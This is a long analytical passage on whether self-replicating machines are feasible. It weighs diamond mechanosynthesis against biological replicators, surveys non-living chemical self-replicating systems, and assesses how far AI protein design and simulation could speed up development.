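The atoms balance, but the hydrogen caps on diamond are difficult to remove, which is why they protect the surface so well. Some enzymes, including those in methane-eating bacteria, can attack similar bonds by inserting oxygen, but the essayist says this step wastes half of the methane's energy. These difficulties don't prove that wet diamond synthesis is impossible, but its defenders have not worked out a reaction for it.

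Silica avoids the conflict, since diatoms (single-celled algae) build silica shells in water. Other organisms make rigid parts from calcium compounds. The essayist accepts this but sees little benefit, because a completely rigid enzyme would work poorly and organisms would probably already use silica inside their cells if it helped with reactions. The evolutionary argument, which Drexler answered in 1981, is weaker than the chemical one. A silica machine with a wet interior would avoid the conflict, but it would lack most of the differences from life that were supposed to make it superior.

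### Wet and dry compartments

A replicator might still combine the two environments. One reader of the essay imagined a solid block full of tubes and chambers, most filled with water and a few holding gas or a vacuum for reactions that need it. Another suggested using wet machinery to digest organisms and multiply, and dry machinery to make valuable products such as computers.

One of the essayist's two objections to compartments without liquid is that small parts would stick together, which is true of loose parts. Two smooth, capped surfaces typically attract each other with an energy of about 0.6 eV per square nanometre, so a part resting on a face of 10 square nanometres would need 6 eV to escape, or about 240 times kT. But an arm on a stiff mounting can pull free. If its stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, bending it by one nanometre stores 31 eV, which is more than enough. Freitas and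 Merkle add that Drexler had analysed sticking in bearings by 1987, and that Feynman had suggested running bearings dry in 1959.

The other objection, that pumping out the chambers would take too much energy, overstates the energy needed. The minimum work is pressure times volume, or about 630 eV for a cube 100 nanometres on a side at atmospheric pressure. That is only enough to extract about 150 carbon atoms from carbon dioxide. A machine could waste 99 per cent of its pumping energy with little effect on its total energy use.

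The essayist's claim that gas would inevitably leak when materials moved between compartments is more serious. A defender replied that *Nanosystems* argues against inevitable leakage and proposes a pump. Some cyanobacteria have solved a milder version of the problem. They take nitrogen from the air with an enzyme that oxygen destroys, although their photosynthesis produces oxygen. They keep the enzyme in separate, thick-walled cells that make no oxygen, and respiration uses up what leaks in. This works because the enzyme can tolerate a little oxygen, whereas exposed molecular tools in a vacuum chamber may tolerate much less gas.

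### One stray molecule

Jones raises the same difficulty in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He writes that anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment knows that the connections to the outside cause all the problems. A medical machine would have to operate in body fluids, which are extremely varied mixtures, and a manufacturing machine would have to take in materials and deliver a product. He concludes that the interior needs an extreme ultra-high vacuum, because stray molecules could permanently damage the mechanism.

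In a very small machine, a vacuum of that quality means having no stray molecules at all. The pressure of N molecules in a volume V is

p = NkT/V

One molecule in a cube 100 nanometres on a side exerts a pressure of about 4 pascals at room temperature. Ultra-high vacuum begins at about 10^−7 pascals, which is 40 million times lower. At that pressure, on average, only one such cube in 40 million would contain a molecule.

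A single water molecule at room temperature travels at about 590 metres per second. In this cube it would hit the walls about nine billion times a second, and any one atom-sized site about 7,000 times a second. Drexler's small assembler takes about five milliseconds per operation, long enough for the molecule to hit an exposed tool more than 30 times. In ultra-high vacuum, the first hit on the same tool would come after about an hour and a half.

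The sacrificial surfaces in Drexler's design could make stray molecules much less dangerous. Suppose these surfaces cover 1 per cent of the walls and capture every molecule that touches them. A stray would be captured in about ten billionths of a second, and would have about a one in 12,000 chance of reaching a particular exposed site before then. The surfaces could hold roughly 12,000 strays before they filled up.

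### Sorting devices and biological pumps

The number of strays depends on how well the machine sorts its intake. An assembler that built a copy of 20 million atoms from carbon pairs would take in about 10 million molecules of acetylene. With the sacrificial surfaces described above, the results would be:

| Wrong molecules admitted | Strays per copy | Chance that one hits a given exposed site |
|---|---|---|
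| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 3.4 in a million | 34 | 0.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | about 1 in a million |

The best biological channels are near the top of this table. A potassium channel admits roughly one sodium ion for every 1,000 to 10,000 potassium ions. Jones cites the calcium pump, which distinguishes calcium from sodium fairly well but makes occasional mistakes. A cell can tolerate them because an extra sodium ion is harmless in salty water and another pump will remove it. He also argues that these pumps work only because they are flexible, so they are poor evidence that a rigid version would work.

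Jones asks for a rigid valve or pump that admits one chosen molecule and excludes oxygen and water with 100 per cent efficiency. A reader of his post proposed a "6 sigma" standard instead, which in manufacturing means 3.4 failures in a million. Based on the figures in the table, that would be good enough for a machine with one exposed tool but poor for one with hundreds. Jones's demand for perfection is therefore stricter than necessary, though this estimate holds only if surfaces capture every kind of stray molecule.

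Drexler's sorting device, the rotating receptor in the wall, is a wheel with pockets that fit one kind of molecule. Jones considers the published design only a rough sketch, but its selectivity is easy to estimate. If a pocket binds the right molecule more strongly than a wrong one by an energy ΔE, and the molecules have time to come and go before the wheel turns, then

wrong / right = (c_w / c_r) × exp(−ΔE/kT)

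where c_w and c_r are the concentrations of the wrong and right molecules outside. Air contains about 500 oxygen molecules for each molecule of carbon dioxide. To admit only one oxygen molecule per billion of carbon dioxide, the pocket would need a ΔE of 0.7 eV. Three wheels in a row could do it with about 0.24 eV each.

These energies are small compared with those of chemical bonds, but large for a difference in binding between two small molecules that don't react. The handles on Drexler's feedstock give a pocket enough to bind selectively, but carbon dioxide has only three atoms and offers much less. A sieve would not help either, because a water molecule is smaller than carbon dioxide or acetylene and would pass through any hole that admitted them. An empty pocket could also carry in any molecule that was nearby.

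Another reader suggested that ordinary filters might already achieve complete purity. Palladium comes close for hydrogen, which passes through the metal as separate atoms, but no comparable metal exists for carbon dioxide. Several stages of sorting could probably produce the required purity in principle, but each stage would add parts for the machine to copy. Tight binding would also increase the machine's energy use if it could not recover the energy when it released the molecule.

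### Making every part

A free-living replicator would also have to make its own catalysts, sorting wheels, pumps and sacrificial surfaces to reach closure. Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, argues that the last 1 per cent of parts may be the hardest. He calls these missing parts "vitamins", after the substances an animal needs but cannot make.

Adding equipment to make a missing part can create new missing parts, because the equipment has parts of its own. If each addition requires r further parts that the machine cannot yet make, the total number it has to add for each original gap is

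1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.5, 10 missing parts grow to 20, and with r = 0.9 they grow to 100. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit and the design never closes. Real machines would reuse parts, which lowers r as the design grows, so closure is easier if the machine can make many things from a few standard components.

Proponents such as Phoenix expect that a few reactions, repeated at different positions, could build diamond machinery of any shape, much as a bricklayer needs only one kind of brick. But the dimer tool that worked best in simulation contains germanium, which a diamond replicator would have to obtain from its surroundings and be able to handle. Catalysts and sorting pockets for other molecules may need further elements and reactions.

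Szabo adds that a small range of materials simplifies the design problem but also leaves fewer possible designs, and there may be no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms that can copy itself. He credits Tim May with observing that counting a robot arm's operations per second is much easier than designing a machine that works correctly through every physical state between raw molecules and a finished copy. A bacterium uses thousands of different reactions to do the equivalent.

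Szabo presents all this as a possibility, and admits that there is no good theory of how complex a closed system has to be. Bacteria show that a closed microscopic replicator can exist in at least one set of materials, but nobody has shown whether one can exist in diamond. Szabo suspects that very fast molecular robots will make a limited class of products without being able to copy themselves.

### Releasing the copy and dividing the shell

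A machine that builds diamond also has to release the finished piece. The essayist compares this with 3D printing, where the object must stay firmly attached to the bed while the printer works. A person can peel plastic off a metal bed afterwards, but diamond grown from a diamond support is part of the same crystal.

Designers could avoid this by building on a support with a few weak bonds, like the carbon–germanium bond in CBN's tools. Breaking four bonds as strong as ordinary carbon–carbon bonds would take about 14 eV, which a stiff arm could supply, and the machine could then cap the broken ends with hydrogen. Alternatively, it could clamp the workpiece instead of bonding to it. The essayist accepts that a diamond seed with suitable groups on its surface would give an arm something to grip, but adds that the arm would need to move in five directions instead of three. This makes the machine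 more complicated, but not impossible.

Division is harder for a machine with a diamond shell. The essayist asks how it could replicate when nothing can remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature. That premise is doubtful, because the dimer tools could remove carbon pairs in simulations. But taking the shell apart atom by atom would be slow and would expose the interior.

A defender proposed making the shell from diamond panels with airtight joints. The parent would build the daughter's parts and panels inside itself, then add the new panels to its own shell. The enlarged shell would unfold like origami into two shells of the original size, and the machines would separate.

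The parent would have enough room inside it for a folded copy. A shell around a 100-nanometre cube, with panels two nanometres thick, takes up 12 per cent of the cube's volume when folded flat. Drexler's 20 million atoms, packed as densely as diamond, take up about 11 per cent. But the copy would have to unfold at some stage, because a complete, rigid copy cannot fit inside a parent of the same size.

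The essayist replied that such a shell would not be airtight. In air at room temperature and 30 per cent humidity, an opening one nanometre long and 0.3 nanometres wide could admit up to 10 million water molecules a second. At that rate, the sacrificial surfaces described earlier would fill up in about a thousandth of a second.

The machine could cap all its reactive groups before it divided, and pump itself out again afterwards. But a layer of water one molecule deep on the inner walls would contain about 600,000 molecules, some 25 times as many as the air in the chamber. Engineers remove this water from full-sized vacuum chambers by baking them for hours or days. Capped diamond repels water, so the layer might be far from complete, but the machine would still need a way to remove it without much heat. Living cells avoid this problem because their fatty membranes are fluid and seal themselves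 as the cell pinches in two, and because nothing inside needs to stay dry.

### How much a long chain proves

Several readers who enjoyed the essay's chemistry thought its overall conclusion was weak. If an argument needs ten independent steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all of them are. Another reader complained that the essay often assumes one method and finds a problem with it, without considering designs that change several things at once.

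The essayist later said that the points were well founded and that many were redundant, so one mistake would not matter much. Another participant in the debate noted that the points are not independent, because many assume that evolution has already explored the useful options. If that assumption is right, most attempts to improve on life will fail for the same reason. The participant added that the essay does not offer enough evidence to be confident in the assumption.

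The essay is poor evidence that a free-living inorganic replicator is impossible, because it would have to rule out every possible design to show that. But its critics have not shown that such a machine is probable either. An engineer would have to find a single design in which feeding, sorting, assembly, sealing and division all work together. If each of those five had an independent 80 per cent chance of working, the whole machine would have about a one in three chance.

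In the essay, "too much energy" means too much to compete with ordinary life. A slower machine could still spread if, as one defender suggested, nothing alive could digest it. Sunlight could power a machine less efficient than its designers hope, but the machine would still have to make its own molecular tools. For diamond, this remains the largest gap in the proposal.

### A factory with pure feedstock and power

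Most of these difficulties disappear if someone supplies the replicator's ingredients. Phoenix compares making every product able to replicate to building an oil refinery and a machine shop into every car. Drexler has said that the grey-goo scenarios grew out of statements in his 1986 book about ideas that were thoroughly obsolete a few years later, and he refers readers to *Nanosystems*. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, GiveWell says it is highly uncertain whether such replicators are possible.

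| Problem | Free-living replicator | Supplied nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Making feedstock | Needs its own catalysts at outdoor temperatures | A chemical plant does it |
| Sorting the intake | Must separate small molecules from air, water or organisms | Needs only a final filter |
| Keeping a vacuum | Needs a microscopic shell and pump | Can use a large chamber that operators bake and pump out |
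| Closure | Must make every part | Can import difficult parts |
| Copying itself | Must divide or unfold its shell | Can pass parts out for assembly elsewhere |
| Releasing finished parts | Unsolved in detail | Unsolved in detail |

Chipmakers already purify some gases to about one part in a billion. At that purity, a factory that processed its own mass in an hour would let in about one stray molecule every 100 hours for each 20 million atoms of machinery. Some units would fail, but the others could keep working, and an operator could replace the damaged section.

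The factory would still have to pass products out of its vacuum without letting air in. A full-sized airlock can do this, since the factory needs to open it only once for each large product and can pump it out before opening the inner door. Inside, selectivity, heat and wear would remain problems, and the machinery would still need a reliable way to detach each finished part from its support.

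## Chemical systems that already copy themselves

Free-living replicators made of soft materials already cover the Earth. In the 2023 discussion of the online essay against grey goo, one participant said that life proves grey goo can exist. Another replied that the essay's definition excluded living things. The first answered that the only known examples still matter when judging whether something similar is possible.

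### What a bacterium proves

An existence proof shows only that the features of the existing thing are possible. Some bacteria make every part of themselves from water, air, dissolved minerals and light. Their existence disproves any argument that a microscopic machine cannot reach closure, feed itself outdoors or build parts accurate to the atom. Bacteria also carry their own instructions. The DNA of *E. coli* has 4.6 million base pairs. Each has four possible forms and so holds 2 bits of information, for a total of about 9 million bits.

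Bacteria copy themselves using soft parts in water. Their enzymes flex, their membranes flow shut as they divide, and thermal motion brings their parts together. A diamond machine in a vacuum could not use any of these methods, so bacteria do not show that it would work, let alone grow faster than they do.

Birds similarly proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Engineers eventually achieved it with rigid wings that do not flap, but birds had not shown in advance that such wings would work. Unlike a self-replicating machine, an aeroplane also does not have to copy itself.

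Every known bacterium also came from an earlier one, so bacteria don't show how to build the first member of a new kind. Chemists who study the origin of life have approached that problem with much simpler systems, a few of them inorganic.

### Growth when copies stick together

These systems rely on autocatalysis, in which the product of a reaction speeds up its own formation. Chemists describe the growth by

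dx/dt = k x^p

where x is the amount of replicator, k is a rate constant and p is the growth order. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is one half, the solution is

√x = √x₀ + kt/2

and each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before. If p is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter.

In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski reported a short piece of DNA that copied itself without enzymes. He started with two three-unit fragments, chemically activated so that they could join. The resulting six-unit strand can pair with both fragments and hold them end to end until they join into a second strand. Adding ready-made strands sped up the reaction, which showed that it was autocatalytic. *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* points out that the strand joins two particular fragments of itself rather than copying an arbitrary sequence.

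Von Kiedrowski measured a growth order of about one half, which means that four times as many strands make copies only about twice as fast. This happens because a new strand tends to stay paired with its template, and a paired strand cannot act as a template. At equilibrium, the concentration of pairs is proportional to the square of the concentration of free strands, so when almost all the strands are paired, the number of free ones rises only as the square root of the total. Strazewski (2019), in *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*, calls this relationship the square-root law and reports that Reza Ghadiri's group found it again in peptides (short chains of amino acids) ten years later.

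The difference grows with each doubling. Smalley's calculation had 60 doublings of one second each, so they took a minute in total. If the first doubling took one second and p were one half, the 60 doublings would take about 82 years, and the last one alone would take 24.

Slow growth also weakens natural selection. Suppose several types of replicator share a vessel and something removes a fraction φ of each type per unit time. With p equal to one half, each type obeys

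dx/dt = k√x − φx

and settles at x = (k/φ)². A type with a 10 per cent higher rate constant ends up 21 per cent more common, but the slower type never dies out. Strazewski calls this "survival of everyone". Under exponential growth, the same 10 per cent advantage would multiply the faster type's lead by about 1,000 for every 100 doublings of the slower type.

*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* (Duim and Otto, 2017) describes several ways to restore exponential growth, or come close to it. Von Kiedrowski later fixed each template to a solid surface, so that a released copy attached elsewhere instead of pairing up again. Another group shortened a peptide so that its pairs separated more easily, which raised p to 0.91. In *Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism* (Colomb-Delsuc, Mattia and colleagues, 2015), ring-shaped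 molecules stack into fibres and copy themselves only at the fibre ends. Gentle agitation broke the fibres, which created more ends, and growth became exponential.

Gerald Joyce and Tracey Lincoln achieved exponential growth and selection with pairs of RNA molecules that make each other. They mixed 12 pairs with all their building blocks and repeatedly moved 5 per cent of the mixture into fresh ingredients. After 20 transfers, the RNA had multiplied about 10^25 times. Only 7 of the 100 molecules they sampled still had their original combination of parts, and a few new combinations had become dominant. But 12 parts of one kind and 12 of another allow only 144 combinations, so the system soon runs out of new forms.

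The designer of a diamond replicator would not need selection and would probably want to prevent it. In Sol Spiegelman's 1967 experiments, an enzyme copied RNA in a test tube. Over many rounds, the RNA became much shorter because the enzyme copied shorter strands faster. A replicator that mutated might similarly lose any equipment it did not need for copying itself.

A diamond replicator would, however, need to separate from its copies, and Drexler did not specify how his small assembler would do this. If two smooth faces 100 nanometres square attracted each other with 0.6 eV per square nanometre, separating them would take 6,000 eV. That is more than 200,000 times kT, so heat would never separate them. If machines stuck to their copies could not work, the population would stop growing after the first round of copying. A motor or outside agitation could supply the energy, as it did for the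 fibres, but the designer would have to plan for it.

### Lasting by being remade

Some natural diamonds are more than three billion years old, and life has lasted about as long. The oldest known fossils of microbes date from about 3.8 billion years ago, according to Harvard Gazette's *A step toward solving central mystery of life on Earth* (2025). Diamonds last because their atoms stay in place. No cell from that period survives, but bacteria still exist because they kept reproducing.

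The chemist Addy Pross calls the second kind of persistence dynamic kinetic stability. Duim and Otto explain that a replicator's persistence depends on how fast it forms relative to how fast it disappears. If each copy makes g new ones per year and a fraction δ of the copies disappears each year, the population survives when g is greater than δ. This turnover normally requires a continuous supply of chemical fuel.

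In this framework, durability helps a diamond machine persist. If the average machine lasted a century, it would need to make just over one copy in that time for the population to grow. A slow replicator that nothing could digest might therefore spread, as one defender of nanotechnology suggested. But outgrowing bacteria requires a high g, which durability does not provide, and the barriers that keep diamond intact also make it difficult to assemble.

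Inert machines would also keep their raw material locked up after they stopped working. Bacteria and fungi break down dead cells and return the carbon to circulation. Diamond replicators that used up the atmosphere's carbon could make no more copies unless they dismantled old machines or found another source. Pross's idea implies that a population of diamond replicators would need its own means of recycling to keep reproducing indefinitely, though it gives no reason why such machines could not exist.

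### Molybdenum-oxide clusters

Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow has found autocatalysis in a system that contains no carbon. For *Spontaneous formation of autocatalytic sets with self-replicating inorganic metal oxide clusters*, Miras, Mathis and colleagues (2020) mixed sodium molybdate solution with dilute hydrochloric acid, which produced clusters of 36 molybdenum atoms linked by oxygen. The team tracked the clusters' formation by light absorption and found an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and a levelling off as the ingredients ran out.

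Other reactions can also produce an S-shaped curve, so the team tested the explanation in two ways. They added ready-made clusters at the start, which removed the initial delay and raised the starting rate. In other runs, they added organic acids that can hydrogen-bond to the clusters, and the reaction slowed. The results are good evidence that the clusters speed up their own formation by weakly binding smaller pieces.

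The details of the mechanism are less certain. Miras and colleagues propose that the 36-atom cluster helps to assemble six-atom units, from which more clusters form. This step is too fast to test directly, so they simulated it. When they left the step out, the simulated clusters almost disappeared. The simulation produced the largest clusters only after they added a rule favouring nearly complete structures. It then correctly predicted that a wheel of 154 molybdenum atoms and a ball of 132 would coexist over a narrow range of acidity.

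The 36-atom cluster also acts as a template for the 154-atom wheel, which forms around it when the solution contains a reducing agent, a substance that donates electrons. In another experiment, a cluster of 12 molybdenum atoms around a phosphate group directed the assembly of a new ring with 124 molybdenum atoms. Crystals appeared within 20 minutes, and the ring did not form without the smaller cluster. Of the non-living systems in this section, this one comes closest to a replicator that builds something other than itself.

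But the clusters pass on almost no information. At the right acidity, the solution always makes the 36-atom cluster, and adding one at the start only makes the others form sooner. Chemists know fewer than ten classes of large reduced molybdenum cluster, so specifying one takes less than about 3.3 bits, and the acidity and the reducing agent supply much of that information.

The experiments show that chemical self-copying does not require carbon. They are not evidence that rigid machines could copy themselves in a vacuum, because the clusters assemble in acidic water and bind selectively to one another through hydrogen bonds and electric charge.

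### The test of crystals as genes

In 1966 the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that life began with clay crystals, and that DNA and other organic molecules took over later. A crystal grows by adding layers that follow the pattern beneath them, and when it breaks, each piece can continue to grow. If the pieces kept the original crystal's defects, and some defects affected how fast a crystal grew or how easily it broke, crystals could evolve by natural selection.

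*Clays and the Origin of Life* describes a 1981 paper in which Weiss used layered silicates to argue that replication is a common property of some large molecular systems.

The crystallographer Bart Kahr and his group tested whether crystals inherit defects (Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues, 2007, *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*). They studied screw dislocations, lines along which part of a crystal has slipped out of alignment. Cairns-Smith had compared these to the holes in a punched card. The team used potassium hydrogen phthalate because clay crystals are difficult to work with. They split each "mother" crystal, let the pieces grow in a solution containing fluorescent dye, and compared the glowing patterns of defects.

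Svoboden Narod's repost of the BBC article *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old* reports that the mother crystal's dislocations appeared in the daughters, but the daughters typically had at least as many new ones. If this happened in every generation, the original pattern would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the dislocations after ten generations. Kahr said that a convincing case for evolution would need far fewer mutations.

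The result is evidence against this crystal as a carrier of genes, but phthalate is an organic compound and may behave differently from clay. Nobody has run the same test on clay. Dieter Braun, a biophysicist in Munich, said the test would require watching crystals a few nanometres in size under water for days, which he called "just technologically very difficult".

### Replicators made of DNA

DNA can also serve as a building material. In this work, its sequences act mainly as selective connectors, and the information is stored in the arrangement of larger pieces called tiles.

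Nadrian Seeman and Paul Chaikin's group at New York University built a row of seven such tiles. *Self-replication of information-bearing nanoscale patterns* (Wang, Sha and colleagues, 2011) reports that this row directed the assembly of a complementary row, which then directed the assembly of a third row identical to the original. The row would carry 7 bits if each position could hold either of two tiles. *Self-Replication of Nanoscale tiles and patterns*, a 2012 conference talk on the work, explains that experimenters have to drive the system through each cycle from outside. Each cycle could then double the number of copies.

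Seeman's group later made larger rafts of folded DNA, called DNA origami, that copied themselves and evolved. According to *DNA and the origins of life in micaceous clay*, one of his last projects introduced mutations into such structures to try to evolve useful materials.

Rebecca Schulman, a bioengineer inspired by Cairns-Smith, worked with ribbon-shaped crystals of DNA tiles. The sequence of tiles across the ribbon stores information, and each new row copies the row before it. Mechanical force breaks the ribbon, which exposes new ends for growth. *Robust self-replication of combinatorial information via crystal growth and scission* reports that 99.98 per cent of bits were copied correctly and 78 per cent of four-bit sequences were still correct after two generations.

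Copying errors alone do not explain why the second figure is so much lower. Each growing end makes about 40 copies per generation, and even after 80 successive copies at 99.98 per cent accuracy per bit, about 94 per cent of the sequences would be correct. Some of the wrong sequences must have another origin, possibly ribbons that started to grow without a seed. The accuracy is still impressive for a system without enzymes. It would allow a 3,500-bit sequence to be copied without a mistake about half the time, although the experiment used only four bits.

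These methods depend on shaking, heating or other outside intervention. Ershova, Minev and colleagues removed that requirement in *Enzyme-Free Exponential Amplification via Growth and Scission of Crisscross Ribbons* (2023). They mixed strands that extend a ribbon with others that cut it by pushing some of its strands aside. At constant temperature, and without enzymes or agitation, the ribbons grew exponentially, doubling in amount about every two hours. However, all the ribbons have the same repeating design. Some also formed without a seed, which the team must reduce to use the ribbons for detecting viruses and bacteria.

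The Harvard Gazette reported in July 2025 that a team had made a simple "self-creating system" from molecules that do not occur in biochemistry, as a model of how life might have started. The astronomer Dimitar Sasselov, who was not involved, said that it mimics key aspects of life. The result extends self-creating chemistry beyond the molecules of life, but not necessarily to inorganic ones, since many carbon compounds are also non-biochemical.

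### How far each system is from a programmable machine

A programmable inorganic replicator would have to copy a long description accurately and build whatever the description specified. A free-living one would also have to make its own energy-rich parts.

| System | What it copies | Information passed on | Who supplies the energy-rich parts | Can it build anything else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | The whole cell | About 9 million bits | The cell makes them from food | Yes, a vast range of proteins |
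| Von Kiedrowski's DNA | One six-unit strand | None | Chemists | No |
| Joyce and Lincoln's RNA | Pairs of RNA molecules | About 7 bits | Chemists | No |
| Molybdenum-oxide clusters | One type of cluster | Almost none | Chemists | One fixed wheel |
| Phthalate crystals | A pattern of defects | A pattern that new defects soon swamp | Chemists | No |
| Seeman and Chaikin's tiles | A row of seven tiles | Up to 7 bits with two tile types | Chemists, who also drive each cycle | No |
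| Schulman's ribbons | A sequence of tiles | 4 bits | Chemists, who also break the ribbons | No |
| Crisscross ribbons | One repeating ribbon | None | Chemists | No |

The molybdenum system is the only fully inorganic one in the table, and its main weakness is the lack of alternative clusters to copy. To program it, chemists would need many clusters that are equally stable under the same conditions, each producing only copies of itself. By contrast, a pattern of defects in a crystal could in principle store a great deal of information, but the phthalate crystals did not preserve it.

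Schulman's ribbons copy a chosen pattern better than any other non-living system, but nothing uses the pattern to build anything else. In a cell, ribosomes translate genes into proteins, which do the building. The sequence in a ribbon specifies only the next row of the same ribbon. A longer sequence would not change this, and a separate device would have to translate it into other structures.

DNA patterns might eventually position inorganic particles, and both DNA-tile papers anticipate some form of this use. It resembles Drexler's 1981 proposal to use soft molecular machines to build harder ones. However, the DNA would do the copying, and someone would have to supply both the particles and the strands.

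The supply of parts may be the largest gap. Ershova's team ordered its DNA strands from a manufacturer, whose equipment is far more complex than the ribbons. The ribbons arrange the strands but cannot make them, so every part is what Szabo calls a vitamin. Bacteria are the only replicators in the table that make their own parts, and they use thousands of different reactions in water to do it.

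## Whether advanced AI could shorten the development

Nobody has built the rigid machines that singularity arguments rely on. Yudkowsky responds that an AI could design them far better than people can. How much time this would save depends on how far calculation can replace experiment, and on how fast the remaining experiments can be run.

### From soft machines to rigid ones

The proposed route is the one in Drexler's 1981 paper, with an AI designing the proteins. Protein machinery makes tools from tougher materials, and each generation of tools makes the next until one can work without water and build diamond. Open Philanthropy calls such routes "soft" and those that start with scanning probes, as CBN's does, "hard". It lists Drexler, Jones and its own adviser Adam Marblestone among those who expect more progress from the soft route.

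Drexler and Jones disagree about where that route leads. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones objects that moving from soft machinery to diamond means crossing between "two completely incompatible environments" and two incompatible design approaches. He does not see how anyone could do this, and says its feasibility is hard to judge without a concrete proposal.

AI has already made the first step much easier. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) says that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and newer AI models that design proteins have removed an obstacle that had blocked his plan for 40 years. He adds that the chain of developments ahead "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices.

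Drexler's position had changed little by July 2025. That month he announced free software for designing and simulating molecular machines, as Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) reported. In the announcement, *MSEP* (2025), he calls the path from today's protein engineering to a self-assembled molecular 3D printer "clear in outline". Many paths lead on from there, and he concedes that nobody has described any of them in detail. He still expects them to converge on the same capabilities, and compares this to surveying distant mountain slopes without a map of the landscape nearby.

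The comparison is fair, but it does not answer Jones, who asked about the stage that Drexler leaves unspecified. Calculations about a finished nanofactory can show that it would obey physical law, but not that anyone can get there from proteins.

A rough calculation shows why the route needs intermediate generations. Protein is about a thousandth as stiff as diamond. A solid protein block 5 nanometres on a side has a stiffness of about 5 newtons per metre, so thermal motion displaces it by about 0.03 nanometres at room temperature. Ten such blocks joined end to end make an arm with a tenth of the stiffness, whose tip moves by 0.09 nanometres. The tip would fall outside the loosest tolerance calculated for placing a carbon dimer about a quarter of the time, and outside the tightest about three-quarters of the time. Enzymes avoid the problem by holding both reacting molecules in one pocket,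 which is difficult when one of them is a large workpiece.

A protein arm could more easily place larger blocks that tolerate bigger errors. A reader of Jones's post mentioned one candidate that Chris Phoenix and a colleague were trying to assemble, cube-shaped molecules with a silicon–oxygen frame and organic groups attached. Such blocks might be an intermediate step, but their builders would still have to get from them to machinery that can handle bare reactive carbon.

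A computational physicist who reviewed the diamondoid scenario in 2023 doubted that the soft route would help with the hardest chemistry. He argued that two dimer tools that react with each other will do so regardless of what made them, and that a computer-controlled microscope holds a tool more steadily than a flexible biological machine would. A commenter in *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, an online discussion of the 2025 software, objected on commercial grounds that protein engineering was supposed to take over much of non-biological industry, yet companies that make hydrogen are building electrolysers that use iridium and have stopped talking about engineered enzymes. The commenter wanted an explanation for this before seeing any more later-generation designs. Most of this commercial record predates AI protein design, so it is weak evidence about what designers can do now, but it suggests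 that a well-designed protein can still lack the robustness needed for industrial use.

### How far calculation can replace experiment

If an AI could reliably calculate the outcome of every reaction, it would need few experiments. The difficulty is that reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV in a calculated barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of

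exp(0.1/0.0259) ≈ 48

A reaction with a calculated wait of one hour might therefore take little more than a minute, or two days.

Nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for anything as large as a tool and its workpiece, so chemists use approximations. The most common is density functional theory, which works from the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one. Its typical errors in reaction barriers range from about 0.05 to 0.4 eV, depending on the version. More accurate methods come within about 0.04 eV for small molecules, which still leaves a fivefold uncertainty in the reaction rate. Computing time for the standard high-accuracy method rises with roughly the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation about 128 times longer, compared with about eight times longer for density functional theory.

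A designer can compensate for some of this by leaving a margin. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration finished a three-year study of the nine proposed diamond tools. The study used density functional theory to analyse 65 reaction sequences and their plausible side reactions. Suppose that each sequence has one critical step, where the barrier to the unwanted reaction must be at least 0.54 eV higher than the barrier to the intended one to limit failures to one in a billion, and that the calculated difference between the barriers has a standard error of 0.1 eV.

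| Calculated difference the designer insists on | Chance that one step falls short | Chance that all 65 are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 eV | 50% | practically zero |
| 0.74 eV | 2.3% | 22% |
| 0.84 eV | 0.13% | 92% |

An AI that searched a huge number of possible tools could reject all but those with wide margins. This is a good reply to the objection that imperfect calculations make design impossible, but a margin protects only against the side reactions that the designer has considered.

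To find the others, designers have to simulate how the atoms move. These simulations advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one of Drexler's million-per-second operations would take a billion steps, or 32 years at one second of computing per step. The online critic who reread *Nanosystems* noted that detailed simulations are hard to extend beyond a trillionth of a second or so, which is a millionth of the time one operation takes.

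Machine-learned force fields are the most promising shortcut. A neural network trained on many quantum calculations can predict the forces on atoms with a small fraction of the computation. If each step took a thousandth of a second, the same simulation would finish in 12 days. A training set that Meta released in 2025 contains more than 100 million quantum calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, which is enough atoms to model a dimer tool and a patch of diamond.

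The online critic did not expect machine learning to help much, because the proposed structures are so unlike anything in the training data. An AI could generate the missing data by running its own quantum calculations on tools and workpieces, then train a network on the results. But the network would still reproduce the errors of the quantum method, which only a better method or an experiment can reveal.

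Protein folding is the best precedent for AI getting around an impossible calculation. Nobody could work out the shapes of most proteins from physics alone, but AlphaFold learned to predict them from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset. CBN's preprints report about 800 attempts at single reactions, all on silicon.

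Moriarty's experiments show another limit. His group gave up on diamond after ten months, largely because it is extremely hard to image. According to the physicist who wrote the 2023 review, only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface atom by atom. Without an image, an experimenter cannot tell whether a carbon atom has gone where it should. Years of calculations on dimer tools had not dealt with this problem because they covered only the reaction. An AI that knew the experimental literature well might have anticipated the problem, and CBN avoided it by working on silicon.

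### How fast experiments can go

CBN's history gives some idea of the pace without advanced AI. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the chemist Damian Allis joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017. CBN reported its first reactions at the end of 2025, so reaching four reactions on silicon took at least 17 years. Future Timeline (2026) quotes Allis as saying he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years.

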